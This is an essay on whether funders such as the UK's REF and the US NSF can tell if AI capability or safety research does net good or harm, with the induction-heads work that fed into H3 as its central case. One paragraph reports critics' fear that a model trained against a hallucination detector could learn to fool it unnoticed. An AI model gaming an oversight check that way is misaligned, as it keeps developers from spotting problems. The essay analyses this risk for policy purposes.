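# Can research funders assess whether AI capability work has a positive or negative impact?

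## What it means for research to have a negative impact

Many funders, universities and journals judge research by its impact as well as its quality, where impact means the effect of the work on the world outside its own field. Most impact scales start at zero, so a project that leaves the world worse off gets the same bottom grade as one that changes nothing. This matters little in many fields, but it is more serious in artificial intelligence. Many researchers expect advanced AI systems to bring a risk of very large harm, and a single piece of work can both reduce that risk and add to it.

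In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how transformers, the design behind most current language models, pick up patterns from the text in their prompts. They traced much of this ability to small components called "induction heads", which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again. This kind of research is called interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a trained model. Researchers often do it for safety, because people who can read a model's internal workings have a better chance of catching deception before it does damage.

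Other researchers soon used the findings to design new language models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, recounts that in December 2022 the designers of a model called H3 published a paper that drew on the induction-heads work. A transformer compares every word of a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces most of that comparison with an operation that needs less computation, so it can handle longer texts. Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the announcement of a successor model, lists "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" among the work that made the model possible. The conference paper, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy*, describes the tasks that guided the design as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability".

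Two reviewers who both wanted AI to be safe and both foresaw H3 could still have disagreed about the original proposal. One could reasonably have judged it good on balance, on the grounds that nobody can check a model they do not understand and that a thriving open field of interpretability is worth a few side effects. The other could have argued that making models more powerful is easier than making them safe and employs far more people, so any new understanding would mostly be used to increase capability, making the proposal bad on balance. In the forum discussion, one person called the field "net-bad", while another thought the value of building it up outweighed some gains in capability. According to the post, publishing such work seems "both pretty risky, and extremely valuable".

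H3 is a product of capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. The induction-heads project was at least partly safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Its contribution to H3 is a capability externality, a gain in general capability that arises as a side effect of safety research. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which gives truthfulness as an example. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more honest or more accurate, and greater accuracy is greater capability. Capability research can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more capable and also improves some measures of robustness.

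Hendrycks and Mazeika judge research by its net effect on the chance of serious harm. They do not count added capability as harm in itself, because a more intelligent model may avoid accidents, though it may also be more destructive in the wrong hands. Safety scores alone are a poor guide to this net effect. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of them correlate highly with general capability and training compute. A better score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect little more than greater general capability.

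### Sign, size and the time of assessment

The sign of an impact is whether the total effect is good or bad, and its size is how large the effect is. The two reviewers of the induction-heads proposal might agree that it is among the most influential projects of its year but disagree about its sign. On a scale from no benefit to great benefit, the pessimist could record the objection only by pretending that the work was unimportant.

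A funder can assess a project from the proposal, before the work is done (ex ante), or after its effects have begun to appear (ex post). Only ex ante assessment can prevent a harmful project, but it rests on less evidence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call it "very difficult" to forecast whether a given research direction will raise the risk to society, though they think researchers may still be able to steer a direction once it is under way. They examined twenty-nine directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI and discussed possible harmful side effects for each. They say that including only directions with no potential for such effects would have left "a very empty document".

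Waiting brings more evidence but weakens control, a trade-off known as the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting also does not always settle whether the impact is positive or negative. According to the forum post, designs like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art, which kept the estimated harm small. Mamba, a later design in the same line that also drew on the induction-heads work, appeared in December 2023 and matched transformers in training efficiency at the sizes its designers tested. An assessor would have had good reason to raise the estimate of harm from one year to the next, although the original research had not changed.

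### Why the sign can be uncertain

Reviewers sometimes agree on what a project will do but disagree about whether that is desirable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention, the transformer's word-comparing mechanism, has led to fundamental improvements in models, and it calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. On that view, H3 is a success for interpretability, while the forum's pessimists count it as a harm. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is not about facts.

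Even reviewers who share the same values may be uncertain about the causal path, because they may not know what the work will lead to. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg gives the case of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Ufimtsev was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg argues that foresight works better when the danger lies in a defining feature of the technology, as with a pathogen deliberately made more transmissible, or when progress is incremental enough to extrapolate.

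The effects of safety research are also uncertain. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers methods that make an AI system follow its operator's wishes more exactly. These methods may lower the risk that the system escapes human control, but they may also raise the risk that a malicious operator uses it to do great harm. The paper calls whether they raise that second risk "a contingent empirical question". *Position* (2026) warns that tools for keeping a model's output within bounds would also be useful to a censor, but it rejects halting alignment research for that reason.

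The effects of a project can be hard to trace even when its aim is narrow and attractive. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire trained a detector for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and then used its results to reward the model in further training. If the method works as intended, the model becomes more reliable and more useful. Critics fear that the model will instead learn to fool the detector. Its developers would then lose a way of spotting problems and might not notice. Goodfire's own researchers describe such techniques as immature and think developers should probably not use them on the most advanced models yet.

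The remaining source of doubt is what would have happened without the funding, since someone else might have done the work soon after. A funder deserves credit or blame only for the difference its funding made. Sandberg discusses the conjecture that, as long as science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology could provide. If so, refusing a grant affects only when people obtain such a capability. But the timing can matter a great deal, and the length of the delay is hard to predict. Independent inventors often reach the same idea at nearly the same time, while other ideas go unused for decades although nothing prevents their use. The designers of H3 acknowledge Anthropic's help, but they might have found their test problems without it, and a reviewer cannot tell from the acknowledgement how many months, if any, the help saved.

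### A simple model

A formula shows how the counterfactual can decide the sign:

N = p·s − q·a

Here s is the number of months of safety progress the project yields, and a is the number of months by which it brings dangerous capability forward. The fractions p and q are the shares of s and a that would not have happened without the project. N is the net effect in months, and its sign shows whether the project's impact is positive or negative. All the numbers in the table are invented.

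| Invented case | s | a | p | q | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the safety gain would have happened anyway | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Four fifths of the safety gain would have happened anyway | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Four fifths of both gains would have happened anyway | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| As in the top row, but with twice the acceleration | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

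The top two rows describe the same project with the same direct results. It produces three times as much safety progress as acceleration, and most reviewers would approve it on that description, but N becomes negative when p falls below 0.3. In general, N is positive only if p/q is greater than a/s, so a discount that applies equally to both gains, as in the third row, shrinks the impact without reversing it. The sign can reverse only if p and q differ. This could happen if several groups were about to publish the same safety result, while nobody else was pursuing the odd idea that became the capability by-product.

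Funders do not normally measure p or q. To estimate p, a programme officer would have to know what other laboratories were working on, including unannounced projects. Following up rejected applicants would help a little, since some of them carry out the project with other money, but that evidence arrives years after the decision.

The other two quantities are not much easier. There is at least a rough scale for a. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Few papers come close to that, so a is usually small and occasionally enormous. Research effort also does not convert directly into months. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier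 AI* (2026), halving a laboratory's research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the final capability level only from 18 months to 22.1, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

The evidence for s is weaker. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how far a month of safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard, but that figure comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgements, not from data. The formula counts a month of safety progress as equal in value to a month of delay, which hides this gap. A reviewer who thought it worth only half as much would halve the first term, and the top row of the table would become −0.15.

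The formula also counts earlier arrival as a harm, which some dispute. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that for people now alive, who will otherwise die of age and disease, fairly early arrival may be worth a high risk of catastrophe. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reviewer who sided with Bostrom and counted each month gained as a benefit would change the minus sign to a plus, making every row of the table positive.

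### Judging the judges

Whether a funder could use reviewers' judgements of impact depends partly on inter-rater reliability, the degree to which reviewers who judge the same item independently give it the same score. Reliability matters more when the scale extends below zero. Two reviewers who give a proposal 4 and 8 out of 10 still agree that it has some value, but scores of −2 and +2 amount to opposite advice, and they average to zero, the same score as a project that nobody thinks will matter.

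Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts what the research later achieves. Studies of medical grant review have examined both predictive validity and agreement among reviewers. Reviewers can agree with one another and still predict poorly, as the Soviet officials who looked at Ufimtsev's work seem to have done. Testing whether a panel correctly predicted a positive or negative impact is especially hard, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the project went unfunded, which nobody observes.

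### Favouring protective technologies

One response is to compare technologies with each other instead of judging each alone. Bostrom's idea of differential technology development is to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The protective technology may make the dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it, as clean energy replaces fossil fuels. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) give the approach a new name and recommend it to government and philanthropic funders. They add that it requires anticipating impacts and influencing timing, and judge that both are sometimes possible.

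Under the formula, the safest choice for such a funder is a project with a useful s and an a close to zero, because the sign of its impact then hardly depends on the counterfactual. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly advise safety researchers to avoid general capability externalities. Sandberg points out that when many funders assess projects independently, one mistaken approval is enough for a harmful project to go ahead, but a protective project also needs only one funder to recognise its value. He expects the approach to work best for protective technologies that act directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

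## The UK's Research Excellence Framework: scoring impact after the fact

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's national assessment of university research. Two rounds have taken place, in 2014 and 2021, and universities have until November 2028 to submit to the next round, REF 2029. Expert panels grade the submissions, and the results help determine how the UK's four higher education funding bodies distribute around £2 billion a year, according to the team that runs the exercise (REF 2029, 2026).

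The panels assess impact after it has happened, so they do not have to predict it, as grant reviewers do, and serious harm would sometimes be public knowledge by the time they met. The REF should therefore be able to record negative impact if any large assessment can.

In REF 2021, impact made up 25 per cent of the overall result. Research outputs such as articles and books made up 60 per cent and the research environment 15 per cent (Firth, 2024, *Assessing research impact and environment*). A quarter of £2 billion is £500 million. Universities submitted 6,781 descriptions of impact, known as impact case studies, so an average one would bring in roughly £74,000 a year. The real figure varies a good deal, because each funding body has its own formula and the best grades earn much more than the rest.

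### How the panels grade impact

Universities submit by subject, and an expert sub-panel assesses each submission under the guidance of one of four main panels, as REF 2029's *Main and sub panels* explains. REF 2021 asked for sub-panel members with expertise in the wider use or benefits of research as well as in the research itself.

In 2021, a case study used up to five pages to describe some research, an effect outside academia and the connection between them. Sheffield Hallam University's *REF2021 guidance documents for impact case studies* (2019) reproduces the official definition of impact as "an effect on, change or benefit to" such things as the economy, public policy, health, culture or the environment. The definition also covers "the reduction or prevention of harm", so if a university's research prevents infections in a hospital, that counts as an impact.

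Panels judge each case study by its reach and its significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* describes reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how much outcomes have improved for them. A change confined to one town can score well on reach, because reach is not measured by geography. The panels then give each case study a star rating. The table shows the REF 2021 definition of each grade and the weight that Research England, the funding body for England, gave it in its main research grant.

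| Grade | Impact, in terms of reach and significance | Funding weight in England |
|---|---|---|
| 4* | Outstanding | 4 |
| 3* | Very considerable | 1 |
| 2* | Considerable | 0 |
| 1* | Recognised but modest | 0 |
| Unclassified | Little or none, or not eligible | 0 |

The lowest grade that seriously damaging research could receive is "unclassified", the same grade given to research that hardly anyone noticed. In England, a harmful project would receive no money under the funding formula, but neither would one with "considerable" benefits.

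The official definition of impact does not strictly exclude harm, since an epidemic is an effect on health and a financial crash is a change to the economy. But the criteria refer to beneficiaries, and a panel could not sensibly apply them to a harmful effect. It could grade the effect by size alone, which would give the worst disasters the highest scores, or decide that nobody had benefited and award nothing.

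The REF partly tests the counterfactual. Under the REF 2029 impact guidance (2025), research "underpins" an impact only if the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it. If a panel finds no "distinct and material contribution", it grades the case study as unclassified. Case studies must explain how the research led to the impact, but the template has no question about whether a rival group would soon have published the same result. Several universities may claim the same impact if each made a material contribution. The grades do not divide the credit between them, so adding up the case studies would overstate the research's total impact.

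### What high-scoring case studies have in common

Outsiders cannot calculate the inter-rater reliability of these grades because the REF does not publish individual panellists' marks. It publishes a profile for each submission, showing how much of its impact received each grade. Researchers have therefore had to work from interviews and the case studies.

Samuel and Derrick (2015), in *Societal impact evaluation*, interviewed 62 evaluators from the health and life sciences panels before the 2014 round began. The evaluators disagreed about what impact was and when it could be said to have happened. Some looked to final outcomes, while others gave weight to the process that led to them. Because the interviews took place before the panels' discussions, they cannot show how much of this disagreement remained afterwards.

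*Writing impact case studies* (Reichard et al., 2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014, inferring the scores from the published profiles. It found that 84 per cent of the high-scoring ones named specific groups that had benefited and gave evidence of reach and significance, compared with 32 per cent of the low-scoring. The high-scoring case studies also linked cause and effect more explicitly and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing normally does.

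The criteria ask for some of this, and a strong impact may be easier to write about clearly, but style may still have influenced some of the grades. Either way, a university that wanted a high score had little reason to discuss side effects or doubts about causation, which an assessor would need to know about to judge whether an impact was positive or negative.

### Grimpact

Derrick, Faria and colleagues (2018), in *Towards characterising negative impact*, coined the word "grimpact" for research that leaves society worse off. They examined three extreme cases. The best known is a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which implied a link between the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) and a supposed new syndrome of autism and bowel disease. The paper described a small number of patients, had no control group and relied heavily on parents' memories.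 Later epidemiological studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, twelve years after publication, and Wakefield lost his medical licence.

MMR vaccination in the UK fell from 92 per cent in 1995 to 80 per cent in 2003, and to 58 per cent in some areas of London, according to van der Linden's *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee. The World Health Organization's threshold for herd immunity to measles is 95 per cent. Van der Linden acknowledges that the fall is not causal evidence, but knows of no other explanation for so large a drop. The submission also cites research in which negative media coverage and reports of adverse reactions to MMR jumped after the controversy, with no such pattern for a comparison vaccine. The direction of the effect is about as clear as it ever is in the study of impact, but its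 exact size is unclear.

The second case is Cambridge Analytica, a political data company. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality app whose users agreed to the academic use of their data. Facebook also let the app collect data on users' friends, and an estimated 50 million profiles ended up in commercial use. Derrick and colleagues connect the affair with undue influence on several elections, including the 2016 Brexit referendum. The evidence for such influence is much weaker than the evidence that the data was misused. The UK's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

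The third case is the economic theory that supported financial deregulation before the 2008 crash. The paper cites a study of 19 economists, 15 of whom worked in some capacity for private financial institutions. Thirteen of those 15 did not disclose this work in the academic publications the study reviewed. Nobody can identify a single article that caused the damage, and according to the paper, economists alone did not cause the crisis.

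The paper identifies four features that these cases share. The ordinary feedback between researchers and the users of their work breaks down. Blame is hard to assign. Somebody crosses a boundary of proper academic conduct. The effect spreads quickly into other fields and countries, where the original researchers and their critics can no longer contain it. For example, the retraction of the MMR paper did not stop the anti-vaccine movement and may have energised it.

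The list is a limited guide to spotting harmful research. The paper covers only cases selected for being extreme, and does not compare them with research that turned out well. Very beneficial work also typically spreads rapidly beyond its original field. The role of misconduct is uncertain too. The 2018 paper found some degree of it in every case, but after four more case studies, Derrick and Benneworth wrote on the LSE Impact Blog that grimpact did not arise from misconduct alone.

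They also argue more broadly that impact assessment rests on an "implicit optimism". Governments press universities to show that research makes a difference, and in practice a change is treated as good if it can be measured. *Grimpact* (Derrick, 2018) finds the same assumption in most official definitions of impact, including those of the Netherlands, Norway and Australia. The US National Science Foundation also asks its reviewers only about benefit. Derrick and Benneworth add that the pressure to produce impact makes grimpact more likely, because researchers lack the time and freedom to choose carefully who uses their findings.

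The first part of the charge is right about the REF's scale. The second part is plausible, but the cases do not prove it, because the MMR paper appeared 16 years before the REF first assessed impact and the financial crisis came six years before.

### The case for counting only benefits

A defender of the REF can answer that it has a narrower job than its critics suppose, which is to reward beneficial impact, and that it should not be faulted for giving no negative scores. REF 2029 lists producing "evidence of the benefits of this investment" among the purposes of the exercise, and the team's slides for panel members (2026) describe the aim of a research system that brings about "positive socio-economic change".

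Even if the framework had grades below zero, nobody would receive one, because universities choose their own case studies. The current guidance tells them to select their strongest examples and does not expect the selection to be representative. A department with the equivalent of 100 full-time researchers submits only six case studies, drawn from research going back as far as 2008, so it would leave out any project that had done harm.

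The panels would have to look for harmful research themselves. They would need powers to investigate, evidence from the people affected and a hearing for the researchers, all during an exercise that already covers every subject in every UK university. They would also have to decide whose losses matter, since research on smoking harms tobacco companies and research behind a tax reform usually leaves some households worse off. Researchers who feared a deduction might avoid contested subjects.

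This is a good defence of the scale, but it leaves the results open to misreading. A department with six outstanding case studies and one disaster receives the same impact profile as a department with only the six case studies. The REF can therefore show that research has produced many benefits, but not that they exceed the harms, and its accounts of public investment omit losses. Derrick and colleagues argue that if impact assessment exists to hold researchers accountable, it should hold them accountable for harm as well, though Derrick concedes that blame is harder to assign than credit. A more modest reform would keep the positive scale and require each case study to disclose known adverse effects, so that a panel could weigh them against the claimed benefit.

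### A machine-learning example

Some of the research that Derrick and colleagues discuss in connection with Cambridge Analytica was machine learning. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell of Cambridge University, with Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research, published a model that inferred people's private traits from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The model, trained on data from about 58,000 volunteers, could tell Democrats from Republicans 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also warned that companies and governments could use such predictions without people's knowledge, in ways that might threaten their wellbeing or freedom.

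Suppose an advertising company adopted the method and a university department then built a case study on this work. Under the 2025 guidance for REF 2029, the department would have about 100 words to summarise the impact, 600 to describe the research and 1,500 to set out what happened. It would explain how the company came across the model, what it built and how its clients gained, perhaps with sales figures and the number of countries involved. It could cite up to six pieces of research and support its claims with up to ten outside sources, such as a letter from the company.

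The panel would have to decide whether the research had made a material contribution to the company's product, and how far-reaching and significant the benefit was. It would count only effects that occurred between August 2020 and July 2028. If the sales figures were sound and the link from the research to the product was convincing, the case study could earn a high grade.

The template would not oblige the department to mention the Facebook users whose politics or sexuality the company had inferred, or to repeat the researchers' own warning. A panellist who knew about such a problem would be in an awkward position, because the guidance asks panels to judge the case study itself, without gathering further material or relying on what members already know. An audit could expose a false claim but might not reveal an omission, because auditors check the department's claims against sources the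 department has chosen.

The rules would also leave out most of what matters for the net safety effect of AI research, because they don't count effects expected after the assessment period. That excludes the possibility that a new method will speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, or that a safety technique will prevent a disaster in the 2030s. A safety team could still claim credit under the clause on reducing harm or risk, but only for an effect that had already occurred, such as a regulator adopting its test or a company changing its practice. The impact of capability research will often be easier to show, because a product and its revenue are simple to document.

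The REF also handles capability externalities poorly. If a UK university had done the induction-heads research, the work's influence on the designers of H3 would not have counted as impact by itself, because the REF excludes effects on academic research from this part of the assessment. But the guidance does allow a university to claim impact when its research informs another group's research, which then leads to an impact outside academia. If a company had made profitable use of a model like H3, the university could have claimed a share of the success, and the side effect that worried the pessimists on the forum would have counted as a benefit.

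### What changes in REF 2029

The 2029 rules treat negative impact the same way the 2021 rules did. The December 2025 guidance keeps the 2021 definition of impact, including the clause on preventing harm, and impact still makes up 25 per cent of the result. The final criteria, published on 11 November 2026, are the first to give all four main panels shared definitions of quality. The REF team says the shared definitions are for consistency and do not change the standard expected at each star level.

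Several smaller changes affect how universities write about impact. A 2,200-word limit replaces the five-page limit. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the final submission template is also shorter and more basic than the old one, and that universities no longer have to flag case studies continued from earlier rounds.

In the 2021 REF, a case study had to be based on research of at least 2* quality. For 2029, the research only has to meet the REF's definition of research, a change meant to avoid excluding local or unconventional work. The old threshold gave some protection against rewarding influential but badly done work, such as the MMR paper, but none against sound research with harmful uses, which is the more common worry in AI.

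The REF team came closest to addressing harm when it discussed "rigour", its initial term for the responsible practices behind ethical impact. It considered how to build these practices into the assessment but decided against a new mandatory element, partly to limit the amount of change. Universities may now describe them if they think this strengthens the case for reach or significance. Departments can therefore gain credit for consulting the people affected by their work, but they do not have to report a failure to consult them.

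Risk may receive more attention in the part of the REF that covers strategy, people and the research environment, whose weight rises from 15 to 20 per cent. Times Higher Education's *Greater research integrity focus ‘likely for REF 2029’* (2026) reported in July that the guidance for this part would focus more on how universities govern research integrity and security risks. This would assess a university's procedures, not the effects of its research. A university with careful procedures could still produce a harmful result, and its impact grade would not reflect the harm.

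## The NSF's Broader Impacts criterion: scoring expected benefit

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges impact before the research begins, so its reviewers have only the applicant's account of what might happen, whereas a REF panel reads evidence of what has already happened. NSF funds basic research in almost every field outside medicine, and Scientific American put its 2026 budget at $9 billion. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports more than 43,000 proposals a year, each taking an average of 120 hours to prepare, and about 8,300 awards.

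### Two criteria and five review elements

NSF reviewers judge every proposal on two criteria: Intellectual Merit, the potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts, the potential to benefit society and help achieve specific, desired societal outcomes. NSF has used this pair since 1997. Before that, the number of criteria ranged from one in 1951 to eleven in 1974, according to a history in *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) by the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy.

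NSF's *Broader Impacts* sums up the second criterion for applicants in one question, "How does your research benefit society?" It gives eight examples of desired outcomes: better science education, public engagement with science, individual well-being, a globally competitive technical workforce, partnerships between universities and industry, national security, economic competitiveness, and better research infrastructure. Applicants may propose others.

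NSF's list of example benefits changes with policy. Its 2024 guide for applicants had a ninth example, the inclusion of women, disabled people and underrepresented minorities, and described the desired workforce as "more diverse" as well as competitive. The current web page includes neither the example nor the phrase "more diverse". NSF can therefore change whether it counts a project's expected effects as a benefit, even if those effects stay the same.

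Reviewers consider the same five elements for each criterion. The table shows them alongside a hypothetical proposal from a university team to develop a training method that lets a language model reach a given level of performance with half the computing power.

| What reviewers assess | What the invented proposal could offer |
|---|---|
| Potential to benefit society or advance desired outcomes | Cheaper AI for American companies and government agencies |
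| Creative, original or potentially transformative ideas | A large saving that no existing method achieves |
| A well-reasoned and well-organised plan, with a way to assess success | Tests on standard benchmarks and a count of the companies that adopt the code |
| Qualifications of the person, team or institution | A record of influential AI papers |
| Adequate resources | A university computing cluster and time on a partner company's machines |

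This proposal could score very well on Broader Impacts. It directly serves economic competitiveness, and it would also serve national security if the armed forces or intelligence agencies used the method. It also fits the NSF's current aims. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who is performing the duties of NSF's director, promises research that strengthens both competitiveness and security, and lists "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery" among the agency's plans.

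A reviewer who feared advanced AI would object to the same feature that earned the high score. Halving the cost of training lets every developer build a stronger model with the machines it already owns, including developers who take few precautions. Competitiveness is also a problem because it is relative. If the method gives American companies a lead, their foreign rivals have a reason to hurry, and companies in a hurry may spend less time on safety.

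The other four elements mostly concern the chance that the project will succeed. That is sensible when everyone agrees success would be good. If the project is harmful on balance, an able team with a sound plan and plenty of computing power makes the harm more likely. In the formula N = p·s − q·a, these elements help a reviewer estimate how large the safety progress s and the acceleration a might be, but not decide which matters more.

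NSF could reply that cheaper AI is a real benefit, that the largest companies would probably find the same saving within months, and that it has funded AI safety research through a separate programme. Reviewers can also write that a method is dangerous, but the elements give no guidance on how much that worry should count. One reviewer might lower the score for it, while another might leave it out as outside what they were asked to judge. The panel then combines everything into a single recommendation, which may not show whether a proposal was marked down for being dangerous or for being dull.

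An applicant can also meet the criterion without relying on the consequences of the research. NSF accepts impacts from the research itself, from activities directly related to it, and from activities that complement it. The invented team could add a summer course for schoolteachers and describe that instead. A good score would then reflect the quality of the course, and the panel would not need to consider what cheaper training might lead to.

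### How much the criterion counts

NSF keeps proposals confidential, so most outside researchers have had to study the short public abstracts of funded projects. Watts, George and Levey (2015), in *Achieving Broader Impacts in the National Science Foundation, Division of Environmental Biology*, had access to the files, and Levey was a programme officer in the division. They used two possibly overlapping samples of proposals from 2000 to 2010. One contained 280 funded proposals in ecosystem science, which they compared with the public abstracts. The other contained 316 proposals from the whole division, half funded and half declined, along with the panels' written summaries and, for funded projects, the later reports.

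In each document they looked for five kinds of activity that NSF then recognised: teaching, wide dissemination, infrastructure, benefits to society, and broadening the participation of underrepresented groups. At least one appeared in 96.4 per cent of the funded ecosystem proposals, but in only 66.4 per cent of their abstracts. Studies based on abstracts alone would therefore have understated what applicants promised.

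Funded proposals in the larger sample covered slightly more of the five kinds on average than declined proposals did (3.4 against 3.1). But benefits to society appeared in 16.7 per cent fewer of the funded proposals than of the declined ones. Watts and colleagues counted this category, the vaguest of the five, only when a proposal made a convincing link to society through civic engagement, such as a museum programme or training for agency staff. They suggest that reviewers may have found it ambiguous or unimportant.

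In every category, the panel summaries mentioned fewer activities than the proposals did. Watts and colleagues conclude that the activities may have had limited influence on the panels' recommendations. The article doesn't report how often reviewers ignored the criterion altogether, and a panel can discuss an activity without writing it down. The study also covers only one division, and its data predate a 2013 reform in which the NSF told reviewers to examine broader impacts as closely as intellectual merit. Before then, many applicants treated the categories as a checklist.

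The project reports allow a rough test of whether applicants kept their promises. Overall, researchers in the funded sample proposed 534 kinds of activity and reported 506. But 82 projects proposed to broaden participation and only 39 reported doing so. Watts and colleagues attribute this mainly to good intentions and poor planning, such as recruitment that did not appeal to the students it was meant to reach. The test covers only activities, as reported by the researchers themselves. It does not show whether anybody benefited, and the researchers had no particular reason to report harm.

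In 2022 the National Science Board set up a commission to re-examine how NSF reviews proposals. The commission surveyed NSF staff, held focus groups and listening sessions, and invited public comments (FABBS, *National Science Board Convenes*, 2026). According to the Board's *Policy Recommendations*, 61 per cent of the staff who responded gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 5 per cent gave more weight to Broader Impacts, and 34 per cent weighted the two equally. Of these staff, 96 per cent found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, but only 53 per cent found it clear how to assess Broader Impacts.

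The two questions received only 204 and 232 answers, all from NSF staff rather than the outside scientists who write most reviews. Staff opinion still matters, because a programme officer reads the reviews and then makes the funding recommendation. If nearly half of these officials are unsure how to assess a benefit the applicant has described, they would probably find it even harder to assess a harm the applicant has not mentioned.

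### Whether reviewers agree

NSF commissioned the research company Mathematica to study how other funders handle the same problem. Chandler, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Funder Instructions and Grant Reviewer Practices*, examined the literature on research outside medicine and on science education. They found that funders define their criteria loosely and let each reviewer decide how to weigh them. When judging wider impact, funders and reviewers focus more on the promised outcome than on how the project would achieve it. NSF's elements are better in this respect because they include the plan, the team and the resources.

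In six large studies that the review covers, reviewers' scores had low reliability, and the scores of funded and unfunded proposals differed little. The choice of reviewers must therefore have decided many cases. Chandler and colleagues distinguish disagreement caused by mistakes from genuine differences of opinion, which can help a funder understand a proposal. When reviewers disagree about whether a project is dangerous, they would often have a genuine difference of opinion, and a funder would lose that information by averaging their scores. The six studies concern grant proposals in general, not the Broader Impacts criterion. Mathematica intended the review to inform the design of an evaluation of how NSF applies the criterion.

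*The Reliability and Validity of the ARIS Broader Impacts Rubric*, by Iverson, O'Connell and colleagues, directly tests agreement on Broader Impacts. The rubric is a scoring guide developed by the Center for Advancing Research Impacts in Society (ARIS), which grew out of NSF grants. It divides the five elements into 16 narrower criteria. Iverson and colleagues tested successive versions between 2020 and 2024. In the last round, 20 researchers used the rubric to score the same four Broader Impacts plans.

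The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the plans rather than between the people scoring them. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The study treats 0.5 as the lower limit of moderate reliability. Its results table shows 15 of the 16 criteria above that limit in 2024, although the text gives the number as 13.

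These coefficients describe the average score of all 20 researchers, and averaging removes much of the disagreement. NSF panels are far smaller. Monmouth University tells its applicants that under the agency's newer rules a proposal may have only two reviews, one of which can come from inside NSF. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, converts the reliability R of an average of k reviewers into the reliability r of one:

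r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

The reliability of an average of two reviewers is then 2r/(1 + r). The table applies both formulas to five of the 2024 criteria.

| Criterion | Average of 20 reviewers (published) | One reviewer (calculated) | Average of two reviewers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Infrastructure | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Characteristics of the target audience | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
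| Links to NSF's desired outcomes | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fit between the plan and its audience | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Two reviewers would agree fairly well on whether a plan has a sensible timeline, but their scores for how well the plan is linked to a desired outcome, or suits the people it is meant to help, would be almost entirely noise. These figures are rough because they rest on four plans, and the coefficient would be low for any group of plans similar in quality. The researchers were also volunteers, 20 of the 87 whom the ARIS leaders had recommended, and may know the subject better than an ordinary panel does.

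Sixteen of the researchers then joined focus groups. One said that on NSF panels "no one really knew what was supposed to be in a broader impact statement". Another admitted that personal bias would play a large part in judging a plan for an unfamiliar audience. The version they tested named only three of NSF's desired outcomes, and the groups wanted it to list all nine. One participant worried that a panel might otherwise penalise an applicant who chose national security.

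The rubric makes the existing question easier to answer, and the participants liked it. But none of its 16 criteria concerns unwanted effects, so the study cannot show how well reviewers would agree about harm. The poor result for desired outcomes is still discouraging, because NSF publishes examples of those outcomes and applicants have every reason to explain how their projects would achieve them. A reviewer looking for harm would have no such list and could not count on applicants to point out the harm.

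### From "Broader Impacts" to "Societal Benefits"

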